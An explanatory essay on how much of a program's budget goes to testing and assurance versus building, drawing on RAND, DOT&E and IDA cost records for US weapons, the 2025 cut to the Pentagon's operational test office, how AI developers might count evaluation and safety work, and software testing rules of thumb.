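# How much to spend assuring AI systems relative to building them

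## What counts as assurance spending, and a share of what

Developers of a complex system, such as an aircraft, a spacecraft's flight software or an AI model, divide their money between building it and assuring it. Assurance covers all the work of establishing whether the system does what it should and is acceptably safe, and of justifying confidence in the answer. For an aircraft, this includes bending the airframe in a rig until the wing cracks, but not designing a stronger wing.

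Whoever holds the budget must decide whether the next dollar should go to building or to checking. That depends on the marginal return, meaning the expected loss that the next dollar of assurance would avoid. Cost records show how past programs split their totals, usually as percentages, but they don't show this return. A percentage for testing can also mean very different things. Based on the same budget documents, one missile program's testing share was either 30 percent or 4 percent, depending on which total was used as the divisor.

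### Kinds of assurance work

Many of the cost records come from the US military, which usually calls this work test and evaluation (T&E), meaning testing a system and judging the results. Developmental testing checks a system against its specification while the design is still changing, for example by putting a model of an aircraft in a wind tunnel. In operational testing, ordinary users try the system in realistic conditions, under testers who are independent of the developer. The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* defines operational testing as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" together with the evaluation of the results. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E, also the name of the office) is independent of the officials who buy weapons and has only an advisory role in developmental testing. Another section of the U.S. Code bars a contractor that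 helped develop a system from any part in setting the criteria for its operational test.

The US Army used both developmental and operational testing in its search for a new camouflage pattern between 2009 and 2015. In the developmental tests, soldiers looked at photographs of uniforms on computer screens, with distance, background and lighting tightly controlled. The operational tests took place with soldiers in the field. Mortlock (2018), who managed the project, recalls in *How much testing is enough?* that senior leaders never quite trusted the screen results and kept asking for more field trials, which cost more and took longer.

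Software engineers more often speak of verification and validation. NASA's *IV&V Overview* describes verification as checking whether the team is building the product right, and validation as checking whether it is building the right product. If a specification requires a valve to close within 50 milliseconds, verification checks that the code does this, and validation checks whether 50 milliseconds is fast enough to save the spacecraft. Independent verification and validation (IV&V) is the same work done by a body with its own staff, management and money. NASA's IV&V program, for example, gets its funding from a central directorate, although projects may also pay it directly for services.

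### Which costs to count

Every assurance percentage depends on which costs count as assurance and what total they are divided by. Most of the unstated disagreement is about which costs to count.

*Test and Evaluation Trends and Costs for Aircraft and Guided Weapons* (2004), from the research institute RAND, gives the Pentagon's standard definition of system-level test and evaluation (T&E). It includes planning and running the tests, analyzing the data, writing the reports, and any hardware that the tests consume, but excludes complete test units. An airframe that engineers load until it breaks is therefore a test cost, while an aircraft built for flight tests is counted under air vehicles. The definition also excludes fixing what the tests find, which counts as redesign and so belongs to building, although a manager may well think of testing and fixing as one activity with one bill. An escaped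 defect, a fault that testing missed and that appears in use, may cost a great deal more, and that money will be counted under operations or repairs.

Facilities raise a different problem because who pays for them varies. When RAND wrote, a program that used a military test range paid for labor and materials plus a proportional share of upkeep, at rates that depended on how much other business the range had that year. *Analysis of T&E Spending and the Cost Impact of Recommendations* (Birchler, Choi and colleagues, 2005) describes how the defense authorization act for fiscal 2003 required central accounts to cover the ranges' overhead in full, so that military programs would pay only the direct costs of use. The Navy's budget for fiscal 2006 carried out the change by moving money from programs to the ranges. The same test would then look cheaper in a program's accounts, although the Navy as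 a whole paid no less. The B-2 bomber and the F-22 fighter needed special facilities that did not exist, and a considerable part of their test budgets went to them. The Air Force's operational test agency covered range costs from its own budget, while its Navy counterpart paid for its own people and travel and left the rest to the program, so, as RAND points out, the same operational test would tend to look more expensive in a Navy program.

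F-22 engineers on non-test teams charged their hours to those teams even when they worked on tests. RAND thought this was one of two probable reasons why testing made up a much smaller share of development on the F-22 than on any other aircraft in its data. The other was that the program had not finished. In one upgrade of the AMRAAM air-to-air missile, the contractor reported simulation as testing, but in other upgrades it was counted elsewhere.

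A survey of Navy programs by Birchler and colleagues shows most clearly how much the measured total depends on which costs are counted. They asked 26 program offices to sort five years of test spending into 12 categories, including test articles, targets and ammunition, simulators, range fees, direct labor, analysis and special equipment. Eighteen offices replied, reporting a total of just over $2.0 billion. The labor of carrying out the tests made up about 20 percent of it. Adding the labor of analyzing results and writing test requirements brought the share to 34 percent, and ranges and other infrastructure made up another 12.6 percent.

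Budget documents were little help. One office's budget exhibit listed $2.696 million for testing at a Navy center in Newport, but the office itself reported $3.752 million. Programs also paid for some tests out of procurement funds, so a search of the development budget would miss those tests. Birchler and colleagues concluded that their total was probably too low.

### What to divide by

Three totals are in common use. Development cost is the cost of designing and testing a system before it goes into quantity production. Program acquisition cost adds the cost of buying the units. Life-cycle cost is broader still. The Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* describes a full estimate as one that includes construction, operations and support, disposal, and the trained people who run and maintain the system, whoever pays for them.

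Mortlock gives cost estimates for two Army programs and divides the test cost by the life-cycle cost. Dividing the same test cost by the smaller totals gives a much larger share, assuming all the test money is part of the development budget.

| | Joint Common Missile | Ground Combat Vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Test and evaluation | $293 million | $417 million |
| Development cost | $970 million | $8,195 million |
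| T&E as a share of development cost | 30% | 5.1% |
| T&E as a share of acquisition cost | 4.2% | 0.9% |
| T&E as a share of life-cycle cost | 4.0% | 0.5% |

Including support in the total hardly changes the missile's percentage, because a missile sits in storage until someone fires it, but it almost halves the vehicle's. Part of the gap between the two programs exists because a missile test usually destroys the missile and statistical confidence takes many firings. Mortlock considers the search for a correct percentage futile and would rather ask whether the tests gave decision-makers enough information. That is a fair warning against copying someone else's number, but a budget holder still has to choose one. Development cost is the more useful divisor for deciding between building and checking, because the money for fuel and spare parts twenty years later would not have been spent on either.

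The share spent on testing also depends on which years are counted. DOT&E's *The Marginal Cost to Programs of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2011) shows that testing was a small part of overall development spending on the EA-18G Growler, a Navy electronic-warfare aircraft, but equaled or exceeded all other development spending in some late years. A single year's share may therefore depend more on how far along the program is than on how cautiously it is run.

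### Shares and ratios

Even with the same costs and the same total, people express the split in two ways. The assurance share is assurance spending divided by a total that includes it. The assurance ratio is assurance spending divided by spending on building alone. If A is assurance and B is building, the share is s = A/(A + B), and the ratio is

A/B = s/(1 − s).

A share of 21 percent is a ratio of 0.21/0.79, or about 0.27, which means about 27 cents spent on assurance for each dollar spent on building. A ratio of r is equivalent to a share of r/(1 + r).

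Assurance's share of total spending is easy to confuse with assurance spending as a percentage of the building budget. The two are almost the same when the share is 1 percent, but a 50 percent share means spending as much on assurance as on building. If a manager with $100 million for building treats a benchmark share of 21 percent as a markup on that budget, they will set aside $21 million, which is only 17.4 percent of the total. Matching the benchmark takes $26.6 million.

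A share of the total converts to a ratio of checking to building only if the total contains nothing else. Testing was 4.0 percent of the missile's life-cycle cost, which converts to a ratio of about 0.042. But that ratio compares testing with everything else, including manufacture and storage, so it can't be used to decide how to divide a development team.

### Four figures for one decoy

The Miniature Air-Launched Decoy (MALD) is a small expendable aircraft that imitates larger ones on enemy radar. In 2013, Dominy and colleagues tried to establish how much its operational testing had cost. They worked at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government. Wojton, Avery and Simpson repeat their findings in *"How Much Testing is Enough?" 25 Years Later* (2019). The program's test plan put the cost at $10 million. The program office estimated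 $36.2 million, or $49.52 million with direct support costs. Under IDA's own list of cost elements, which also includes direct support, the total was $54.8 million.

Operational testing was 0.6 percent of acquisition cost by the test plan and 3.0 percent by IDA's list. Both percentages fit the same acquisition cost of about $1.8 billion, so the fivefold difference could come entirely from the testing figures. At that acquisition cost, the two program-office estimates are roughly 2.0 and 2.7 percent.

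A spread that large can change how a program is judged. DOT&E put the average across 76 programs at about 0.65 percent, with only seven programs above 1.51 percent. MALD was an ordinary program according to its test plan but among the few most test-heavy by IDA's count, although the testing was the same.

A 1994 symposium of military analysts and testers led DOT&E to start work on a database of test costs, but the department never completed it. When Wojton and colleagues reviewed the symposium's agenda 25 years later, they rated progress on the visibility of test costs as "minimal". The services had no standard terms or accounting method. Planning documents usually contained estimated costs, but offices tracked actual costs inconsistently. RAND had earlier found no central store of government test costs. It also found offices that archived or threw away their records within a few years of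 spending the money. In December 2017 Congress ordered the department to work out within a year how to collect consistent data on developmental, live-fire and operational test costs and store it in an electronic database, according to a note in the U.S. Code. Two years later, IDA still found no standard method.

The department-wide total is uncertain for the same reasons. The Defense Business Board (2016), a panel that advises the Pentagon, cited an IDA estimate of about $8.23 billion for fiscal 2014 and $9.05 billion for 2016, and listed the indirect costs as unknown. DOT&E plans to support its operational assessments with data from contractor tests, developmental tests and systems already in use (*2025 Annual Report*). That may well save money, but it will also make it harder to separate the cost of operational testing from the cost of other testing.

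The historical figures still have some value. Contractors have reported costs to the Pentagon in a standard structure for decades, and RAND judged that these reports generally give a useful picture at a high level but are less consistent in the finer breakdowns. A contractor's total for system testing on a large aircraft program therefore deserves more trust than a government test bill or a figure for any one type of test.

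### The boundary in AI

AI developers have no shared cost structure of this kind. The activities that someone might count as assurance at a frontier developer, meaning a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models, include:

- AI evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do, such as whether it can break into a computer network;
- red-teaming, in which people or other programs attack a model on purpose to make it misbehave;
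- safeguards, which run while the system is in use, such as classifiers that detect misuse;
- alignment research, on how to make models act as their developers intend;
- interpretability research, on how models work internally;
- audits and reviews by outsiders.

Anthropic, for instance, has an Interpretability team, a Frontier Red Team that analyzes its models' implications for cybersecurity, biosecurity and autonomous systems, and a Societal Impacts team that studies how people use AI and works with the company's Safeguards staff. It also has an Economic Research team, whose studies of work and productivity are hard to call assurance under any definition. METR (2026), an outside nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a review of the section on automated research and development in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, then published an updated review in anticipation of changes to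 the report. If a reviewer has its own funding, little of the cost of such work will appear in the developer's accounts.

Evaluations, red-teaming and audits easily fit the definition of assurance, but safeguards fit less well. A misuse classifier is part of the product, as an ejection seat is part of a fighter jet. On that reading, running classifiers is an operating cost, and only testing whether they catch what they should would count as assurance spending.

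Research is harder to classify because some safety work also improves the product. A model that follows instructions faithfully and does not invent facts is both safer and easier to sell. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model using people's ratings of its answers, grew partly out of alignment research and became a standard step in making chatbots that customers want. In an aircraft program, separate teams handle testing and design, and their spending is recorded separately. In alignment research, the same few people may discover a bad tendency, train it away and measure the result within one experiment. Interpretability tools that help to justify confidence in a model may also help to debug it.

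A company can seldom say whether it would have paid for the work anyway, for commercial reasons, and it has an interest in the answer. That makes it hard to count only the work it would not otherwise have funded. Counting all such research will make a developer that wants to look careful look better, while counting none of it will understate what the developer knows about its models. The F-22 problem also applies here, because engineers who run evaluations every day while training a model are likely to appear in the accounts as model-builders.

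The divisor is also unsettled. It could be a company's total spending, its research spending, its headcount or its AI R&D compute, meaning the computing power used for research and training but not for serving customers. A dozen researchers who study small models are a noticeable share of the payroll but may use only a tiny share of the compute.

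## Cost records of weapon and aircraft programs

In the early 2000s, some managers of US weapon programs proposed far smaller test programs than their predecessors had run, partly because they expected simulation to replace expensive flights. Senior officials wanted to know whether the proposed test budgets were large enough, but their cost analysts could not say with much confidence because some of their tools were based on programs 15 to 30 years old. The Air Force asked RAND for newer figures.

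### Testing as a share of development cost

RAND found that testing averaged about 21 percent of development cost for seven military aircraft and 15 percent for seven guided weapons. The ratios of testing cost to the rest of development cost were therefore about 0.27 and 0.18.

The aircraft were the F/A-18E/F and F-22 fighters, the B-2 bomber, an upgrade of the B-1 bomber, the C-17 transport, the T-45 trainer and the V-22 tiltrotor. The weapons were the original AMRAAM missile and its later improvements, the AIM-9X and JASSM missiles, the JDAM guidance kit, the JSOW glide bomb and the Sensor Fuzed Weapon. The programs included both new designs and upgrades, and the F-22, V-22 and JASSM programs were still running.

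RAND counted what contractors and the government spent on testing whole systems during development. It left out tests of single components, such as a landing gear, because suppliers include that work in the price of the part. It also left out acceptance tests of production units, later follow-on tests, and range overheads that Congress funds directly. If RAND had been able to count component tests as testing instead of building, both averages would have been higher, so 21 and 15 percent are probably low estimates of the share of development spending that goes to testing.

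The government's own spending on testing was larger than RAND had expected, because the analysts had assumed it would shrink as contractors took over more of the work. Where they could get figures, the government's spending was substantial, and for guided weapons it generally exceeded the contractor's test spending. Calculating a missile's testing share from contractor reports alone would therefore usually miss more than half of the test spending.

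RAND published individual programs' shares only as bars on a chart and kept the dollar figures in a restricted supplement. The F-22's share was by far the smallest among the aircraft, at least partly because of its unfinished tests and its timekeeping practices. Without it, the average would be higher than 21 percent. RAND's *Assessing the Effects of Test and Evaluation on Acquisition Program Schedules* (2005) reports that testing occupied 26 to 58 percent of the development period for aircraft, with an average of 44 percent. For guided weapons, the range was 31 to 92 percent and the average was 59 percent. Testing therefore takes up a much larger share of a program's schedule than of its budget.

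The 2004 study gives averages for four multiengine fighters, whose flight hours and test months match those of the F-14, the F-15 and two generations of the F/A-18. Contractors spent an average of $796 million in 2001 dollars on testing each fighter, with a standard deviation of $59 million, or 7 percent. Their other one-off development costs averaged $1,815 million, with a standard deviation of 25 percent. Testing a fighter seems to have cost about the same whether the rest of its development was cheap or expensive.

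This matters for anyone using a percentage as a benchmark. If a fighter had $796 million of contractor testing, testing would be 37 percent of the total when other development costs were one standard deviation below the average and 26 percent when they were one standard deviation above, even though the tests were the same. (Both shares are higher than RAND's 21 percent mainly because this total leaves out the cost of building the test aircraft.) Four programs are few, but they suggest that the share may depend more on the cost of the design than on the thoroughness of the testing.

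### No clear trend in thirty years

RAND saw no clear trend in the overall cost of testing over the previous 20 to 30 years, and concluded that testing had remained a fairly constant share of development cost since the early 1970s. This is surprising because individual tests had become much more productive. Engineers testing the first F/A-18 for metal fatigue in the late 1970s used 615 strain gauges and 132 data channels. For the F/A-18E/F in the mid-1990s, they used 1,643 gauges and 1,560 channels, with about half the labor.

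Programs appear to have used the savings to do more testing. During development, testers certified the first F/A-18 to carry two combinations of weapons and the later version to carry 29. Stealthy aircraft, which first appeared in this period, needed special test facilities and tighter security. If anything, flight-test periods became longer. RAND thought that growing complexity and fuller test programs had probably absorbed the savings, but it had no data to separate one effect from another.

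The finding of a constant share depends mostly on what contractors spent, because RAND could not get reliable government test costs for the older aircraft. Where RAND did have figures, the government's share of flight-test costs rose from at most 17 percent on the F-14 and 27 percent on the first F/A-18 to 52 percent on the F/A-18E/F and a projected 65 percent on the F-22. If contractors' testing stayed level as a share of development while the government's part grew this much, testing as a whole took a growing share. Some of that growth may only reflect higher range fees.

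Simulation had not produced the savings that program managers were promising either. The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon, reported in 1999 that it could not verify claims of substantial savings from simulation. The people RAND interviewed considered simulation a good investment because it made live tests less risky and often shorter. In many programs, however, the models were not good enough to replace live tests.

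### Three ways to estimate a test budget

RAND describes three methods of estimating what a test program will cost. An estimate by analogy starts with the actual cost of a similar earlier program and adjusts it for the differences. A parametric estimate uses an equation, called a cost-estimating relationship, fitted to many past programs. In a build-up, testers list the flight hours, targets and range time they expect to need, multiply each by its rate and add the results. A build-up fits the particular program best, but it requires a test plan, and it tends to come out too low when the plan makes no allowance for canceled flights and repeated tests.

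RAND's preferred equation for aircraft estimates the contractor's total test cost, T, from the contractor's other one-off development cost, D, with both in millions of 2001 dollars:

T = 215.9 + 0.2757 × D

If D is $2,000 million, the equation gives a test cost of $767 million, which is 28 percent of the two combined. If D is only $500 million, it gives $354 million, or 41 percent. The share is larger for the smaller program because $216 million of the test cost is fixed. An alternative version of the equation also implies that the share falls as programs grow, since doubling the development cost raises the test cost by only about 75 percent.

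The equation accounts for about 90 percent of the variation in test cost among the ten programs used to derive it, but that figure overstates its accuracy. Its standard error is $357 million, nearly half of the predicted cost in the first example. The B-2 was also so much bigger than the other programs that it may be responsible for much of the fit. And an estimator has to supply D at the start of a program, when nobody knows it well, so if the development estimate is too low, the test budget will be too.

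For missiles, RAND could include government spending and the number of guided launches, L:

T = 15.34 + 0.07078 × D + 1.401 × L

A missile with 30 test launches and $500 million in other contractor development costs would need about $93 million for testing, or 16 percent of the combined total. The launches account for $42 million of the testing cost. No satisfactory equation covered unpowered weapons such as JDAM.

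In another of the equations, each additional month of flight testing is associated with about $5.3 million more in contractor cost, plus $1.7 million for each aircraft in the test fleet. With six aircraft, a one-month delay would add about $15.5 million, even if the testers learned nothing more from it.

RAND advised estimators outside the test organizations to combine analogies with equations and check the result against simple measures such as the cost per flight hour or per missile shot. These methods help spot a test budget that is out of line with earlier ones.

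### Operational testing in 76 programs

The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) gives a very different figure from RAND's, but it covers only operational testing. In a 2011 review, the services' test agencies and IDA found that this testing averaged 0.654 percent of acquisition cost, and only seven of 76 programs exceeded 1.51 percent. DOT&E put the figure at 0.4 percent for the aircraft carrier CVN-78. The review called these costs "marginal", meaning what operational testing adds to a program's bill, not the marginal return on testing.

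| | RAND, aircraft | RAND, guided weapons | DOT&E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 7 | 7 | 76 |
| Costs counted | All system testing in development | All system testing in development | Operational testing only |
| Divided by | Development cost | Development cost | Acquisition cost |
| Average share | 21% | 15% | 0.654% |

The two results are compatible, because DOT&E counted only operational testing and divided its cost by a much larger total, development plus production. Suppose an aircraft costs $2 billion to develop and $10 billion to produce. At RAND's average share, all its system testing would cost $420 million. At DOT&E's average, its operational testing would cost 0.654 percent of $12 billion, or $78 million. Operational testing would then be less than a fifth of the cost of all testing, which is believable. On the EA-18G Growler the share was far smaller, at about $11 million out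 of $243 million.

The choice of divisor also suited DOT&E, which had an interest in showing that its tests were cheap. In the early 1990s, the office had similarly pointed out that live-fire testing for the C-17, in which testers shoot at a system to see how it survives, cost about as much as the tail of one plane. Such comparisons are a fair reply to the claim that operational testing makes weapons unaffordable, but they don't help decide how much of a development budget to spend on tests. The cost of testing is also uncertain, since estimates for the MALD decoy differed fivefold depending on which costs the analysts included.

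DOT&E found that a low acquisition cost was the main reason testing took a high percentage of a program's cost, and it set the boundary between small and large programs at $500 million. A realistic trial needs trained crews, a range, a stand-in for the enemy and people to analyze the data, whether the military plans to buy fifty units or five thousand. A $5 million trial is 2.5 percent of a $200 million program but only 0.05 percent of a $10 billion one. The second factor was the type of program. New developments generally cost more to test than modifications, and modifications more than follow-on tests. The third was the price of ranges and of test articles that the trial destroys.

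### Spending late in the program

Test spending on the Growler lagged behind other development spending, according to DOT&E's year-by-year figures. Other development spending peaked at about $380 million in fiscal 2006, and test spending peaked two years later at about $74 million. By the end of fiscal 2006, the program had spent just over half of its other development money but less than a fifth of its test money, with future years included in both totals. For fiscal 2012, the Navy planned to spend about $23 million on testing and $17 million on other development.

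This timing makes test budgets vulnerable. RAND explains that most of the test money comes due after cost overruns and delays elsewhere have become visible, when managers are under considerable pressure to make up for them by testing less. Managers can still cancel next year's flights, but they can't recover money already spent on a late design.

Global Hawk, an unmanned reconnaissance aircraft, lost planned testing in this way in the late 1990s. An early plan for its user trials called for 9,900 flight hours and as many as ten aircraft. According to RAND, when developmental problems used up time, managers shortened the test period and halved the number of aircraft. The aircraft flew 712 hours in the whole flight-test program. The wider program it belonged to stayed within its initial budget and ran only seven months over schedule, but those figures don't show the cuts to testing.

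Some test money is spent early, however. Contractors for the four fighters with detailed figures had spent 45 percent of their test budget by the first flight, since wind-tunnel work and structural tests come before it. Birchler and colleagues found that Navy programs did most of their test spending in the middle phases. Flight tests and operational tests are the most exposed to cuts, and they are also the first tests of the complete system under realistic conditions.

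### Ranges and staff

Program budgets leave out much of the cost of maintaining the capacity to test. The Pentagon must keep ranges, wind tunnels and skilled staff even in years when few programs need them. The Defense Business Board's *Best Practices for the Business of Test and Evaluation* (2016) reported that the test infrastructure had 23 major ranges and test sites and about 26,000 military, civilian and contract staff.

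The board's totals for the whole test enterprise, $8.23 billion in fiscal 2014 and $9.05 billion in 2016, came from an IDA study that the board said depended on many caveats and assumptions. The board could not establish the total number of people involved. Adding these totals to the programs' own test spending might count some money twice, because programs pay fees to the ranges.

Keeping old facilities open also costs money. The board found that legacy programs were a common reason for keeping expensive assets, and that nobody had properly analyzed what else the money could have bought. A decade earlier, one contractor had made a similar point to RAND, calling the government ranges "overfacilitized but undermodernized". A developer considering building its own test facilities faces the same problem on a smaller scale, because the facilities continue to cost money after the project that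 justified them ends.

### Arguments for spending more and for spending less

The Defense Science Board's 1999 review found that the content of most Defense Department test programs was already "at or near minimum". RAND quoted this finding and found little controversy about the scope of testing among the people it interviewed. Many of them worked in testing or depended on it, so their agreement is weak evidence. The growth of software is a better reason to expect higher spending. More functions and more connections between systems mean more combinations to check, and RAND expected test costs to rise unless testing became more efficient.

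Managers have an incentive to see testing differently, because a failed test can force a redesign and a retest at their expense. DOT&E had heard the complaint that a "dollar spent on T&E is a dollar spent looking for trouble". This is accurate, but it is an odd objection to testing because the problems exist whether or not anyone looks for them.

Waste in how the Pentagon tests is a stronger argument for spending less. Some contractors told RAND that range staff were overly cautious, followed rigid procedures and did not worry enough about cost. In 2004 the Navy's top officer set a goal of cutting test costs by 20 percent. The survey of Navy test spending was part of that effort, and one program estimated that its reply had taken 320 staff-hours. Birchler and colleagues found several plausible savings. The Navy could use simulation in place of some trials that set off explosives near a ship,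 combine tests with fleet exercises, and test earlier, while design changes are still cheap. Testing earlier may mean spending more on tests at first to spend less on repairs.

The Defense Business Board blamed the incentives of the bodies that oversee testing. Up to 30 of them might have to approve a large program's test plan, and many could demand another test without having to fund it or answer for the delay. The board believed this produced an impossible drive toward "zero risk". It recommended giving testers a stake in budget and schedule, and cited companies where a business leader usually has the final vote and a product may ship with known gaps that the next version will fill.

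That comparison is limited because a company can correct a disappointing product in next year's model, but a crew in combat has to use the weapon it has. Making testers answerable for the schedule would also give them the reason managers already have to overlook problems. The board had found that the true costs of testing were unknown, so although it could describe bad incentives, it couldn't show that total spending on testing was too high.

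People who want to cut testing often want to save time more than money, but there is little evidence that tests are to blame for delays. RAND studied why ten weapon programs had taken longer than planned and found causes such as technical difficulty, unstable funding and changing requirements, but not usually testing. When testing did cause delay, it was mostly by revealing a technical problem that then had to be fixed.

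The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, came to a similar view. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) compares testing to a canary in a coal mine because it reveals how unrealistic a program's initial plans were. The average expected time to deliver a first usable capability had grown from about 10 years for 82 major programs in 2019 to about 12 years for 79 programs. GAO wanted programs to involve testers when setting their strategy, test in short, repeated cycles, use detailed digital models of the system and keep asking users for feedback. The Pentagon's policies for its largest programs mostly did not require these practices. GAO did not ask for a larger test budget. The Pentagon fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly accepted five and rejected one.

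### The 2025 cut to the operational test office

In May 2025 the Pentagon cut back the office that oversees operational testing (DOT&E). The office approves the test plans for major programs, monitors the tests and reports the results to the defense secretary and Congress. The services run the tests themselves, so the cut reduced supervision but not the services' test budgets.

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the order in a May 27 memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025). He limited the office to 30 civilians, including at most one senior executive, and 15 military staff. He put its senior executives on leave, installed a new acting head and told contracting officers to end all contractor staff support within seven days. He wrote that an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory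 functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the changes would save "more than $300 million per year".

The memo contains no calculation behind the figure of $300 million a year in savings. In a letter to Hegseth published in August 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross put the budget cut at almost 80 percent (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). Together, the two figures imply an earlier budget of around $375 million a year. Salaries can explain only a little of the saving. Even if each of 100 civilian posts had cost $250,000 a year, removing them would save $25 million. Most of the saving would have to come from contracts and other spending. Warren and Norcross asked who had produced the estimate and what analysis supported it. They wrote that, as of May 2026, the department had provided no justification for the reorganization.

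The $300 million saving is about 3 percent of the $9.05 billion that the Defense Business Board gave for the whole test enterprise in 2016. The saving is real if independent oversight mostly duplicates work that the services do anyway, as the memo asserts without conclusive evidence. But it could disappear if oversight catches even one serious fault that the services would have let through.

Sources differ on the size of the staff cut at the Pentagon's testing office. A defense official quoted in Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) said the office had 94 people, including military staff, and called the reduction more than 50 percent. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), citing GAO's findings, gives a starting figure of 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them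 filled. A cut from 126 posts to 30 is 76 percent. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) breaks down the civilian posts by division, and they add up to 89 in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026, which suggests that the office later regained some of them.

CBS News reported that the Pentagon notified IDA, a contractor that had analyzed test data for DOT&E for decades, that it was terminating all of IDA's tasks for the office. IDA also managed the department's store of raw test data, so for about two months the remaining staff could not properly use it while they were taking over programs from colleagues who had left.

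GAO examined the results between January and June 2026. It found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity to oversee tests. The staff who assess individual programs told GAO they now had more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They thought this increased the risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. These are the views of people whose office had just lost most of its posts, and a year is too short for many faults to appear in service. The interruption in access to data and the loss of secure workspace for classified programs are firmer findings.

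The number of programs under DOT&E's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Breaking Defense reported that some had been canceled or merged with others and that the office decided others no longer needed oversight, so the drop doesn't measure how many programs lost supervision they needed. Fast-track programs are a clearer gap. Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to widen its oversight of a streamlined route for fielding weapons quickly. By February 2026, the office was watching only 15 of about 110 such efforts (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). Its staff told GAO they feared that the services could use this route to avoid operational and live-fire tests.

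Congress responded in the defense act for fiscal 2026 by requiring the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its statutory work. But in November 2025 Hegseth ordered a wider reform of weapons buying that included even less test oversight. By the end of July 2026 the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website, and Terrill (2026), in *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*, reported that congressional leaders were demanding an explanation. Those reports were among the few public records of operational test results, and without them outsiders will find it harder to judge whether the cut saved money.

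### Whether past programs spent the right amount

RAND recorded what testing cost and deliberately did not assess whether the tests were sufficient. Its averages reflect what managers, testers and Congress bargained for, often late in a program and under pressure from overruns. The average is too low if most programs tested too little and too high if most repeated tests needlessly, and an equation fitted to those programs will carry the error into estimates for the next one. A program with a 10 percent testing share may have tested efficiently, skipped something important, or had an unusually expensive design.

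To judge the amount, a budget holder would need to know what problems the last part of the testing revealed and what more testing would have revealed. The 2005 RAND briefing has rare evidence on the first question. It lists 17 major problems that flight testing revealed in five aircraft programs and shows how much of the testing was complete when each one appeared. Fourteen had appeared by the time testing was a quarter done. The other three appeared between 40 and 60 percent of the way through. They were fatigue in the C-5A's wing, a rudder problem on the F-117 and shock-induced oscillations on the B-1A.

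That pattern fits diminishing returns, since the first quarter of testing found far more problems than the rest. The later testing may still have been good value, because a fatigued wing can cost more than many smaller faults combined. RAND's list doesn't estimate what any of the 17 problems would have cost in service, and it can't include faults that flight testing missed.

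## Surveys and effort data from software, avionics and chip projects

Software engineers often say that testing takes half of a project. That is more than double the 21 percent of development cost RAND found for military aircraft, but the two figures measure different things. Most versions of the software claim go back to experienced managers' impressions, and the versions differ on whether the half is time or money and whether testing includes fixing bugs. Chip design has more data, because one survey series has collected engineers' answers about verification since 2007. Civil aviation has little public cost data, but its rules require more checking where a failure could do more harm.

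### Where "half the project" comes from

Fred Brooks managed the development of IBM's System/360 operating system in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he gave a rule of thumb for scheduling a software task: a third of the time for planning, a sixth for coding, a quarter for testing components and early versions of the system, and a quarter for testing the complete system. Testing therefore gets half the schedule, three times as much as coding.

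Brooks wrote that he had used the rule successfully for some years. He also examined projects with conventional schedules and found that few had planned to spend half their time on testing, but most ended up doing so. He did not say how many projects he examined or give their figures. He described typical software estimates as "supported by little data, and certified chiefly by the hunches of the managers".

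Brooks's rule divides a project's schedule, and the shares of its cost can be quite different. If a project lasts twelve months, with 10 people during the four months of planning and 30 afterward, planning takes 40 person-months, coding 60 and testing 180. Testing is then half of the schedule but 64 percent of the labor. Brooks also counted debugging as testing, while the Pentagon's definition of test costs does not include it.

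The best-known cost figure comes from a 2002 article by two IBM researchers, Brent Hailpern and Padmanabhan Santhanam. They wrote that the cost of debugging, testing and verification in a typical commercial organization "can easily range from 50 to 75 percent of the total development cost". Their statement is about a typical organization rather than a sample of real ones. The National Academies quoted it in a footnote to a 2010 report on defense software. The report's main text gives a lower range, 30 to 50 percent of total project cost, and credits it to "diverse studies".

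Later writers have dropped the qualifications. *Dynamic Code Coverage with Progressive Detail Levels* (2013) cites the IBM article for the same 50 to 75 percent, but applies it to testing and debugging in software development generally rather than in a typical commercial organization. *Optimum Testing Time of Software using Size-Biased Concepts* (2019) puts the software industry's spending on "testing alone" at "about 50-60%" of development cost. A reader who took that literally would think repairs needed a separate budget, though the 2002 figure already included them.

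Other rules of thumb give different figures. NASA's software handbook allows 22 to 40 percent of the schedule for integrating and testing flight software. *10 Productivity Aphorisms*, a list on spinellis.gr, allots 60 percent to design, 15 percent to development and 25 percent to testing. Coding gets about the same share as in Brooks's rule, but testing gets half as much. In *Software Defect Origins and Removal Methods*, Capers Jones, a consultant who specialized in software measurement, puts the cost of finding and fixing bugs at about 50 cents of every dollar spent on development and maintenance. His figure includes years of repairs after release.

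| | Share | What it counts | Divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks | 50% | Testing and debugging | Schedule |
| Hailpern and Santhanam | 50–75% | Debugging, testing and verification | Development cost |
| National Academies | 30–50% | Software assurance | Total project cost |
| NASA | 22–40% | Integration and testing of flight software | Schedule |
| Jones | About 50% | Finding and fixing bugs | Development and maintenance cost |

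Half is a believable share for testing and debugging combined on a large software project, since people with long experience arrived at it independently. None of these sources supports that figure for testing alone, without the bug fixes.

### What software organizations report

Surveys may not improve on rules of thumb, because many respondents have no records to consult. CISQ, an industry consortium, concluded in *The Cost of Poor Quality Software in the US 2018 Report* (2018) that most software organizations did not collect data on what quality costs them. An executive who reports a percentage for testing is therefore usually estimating it.

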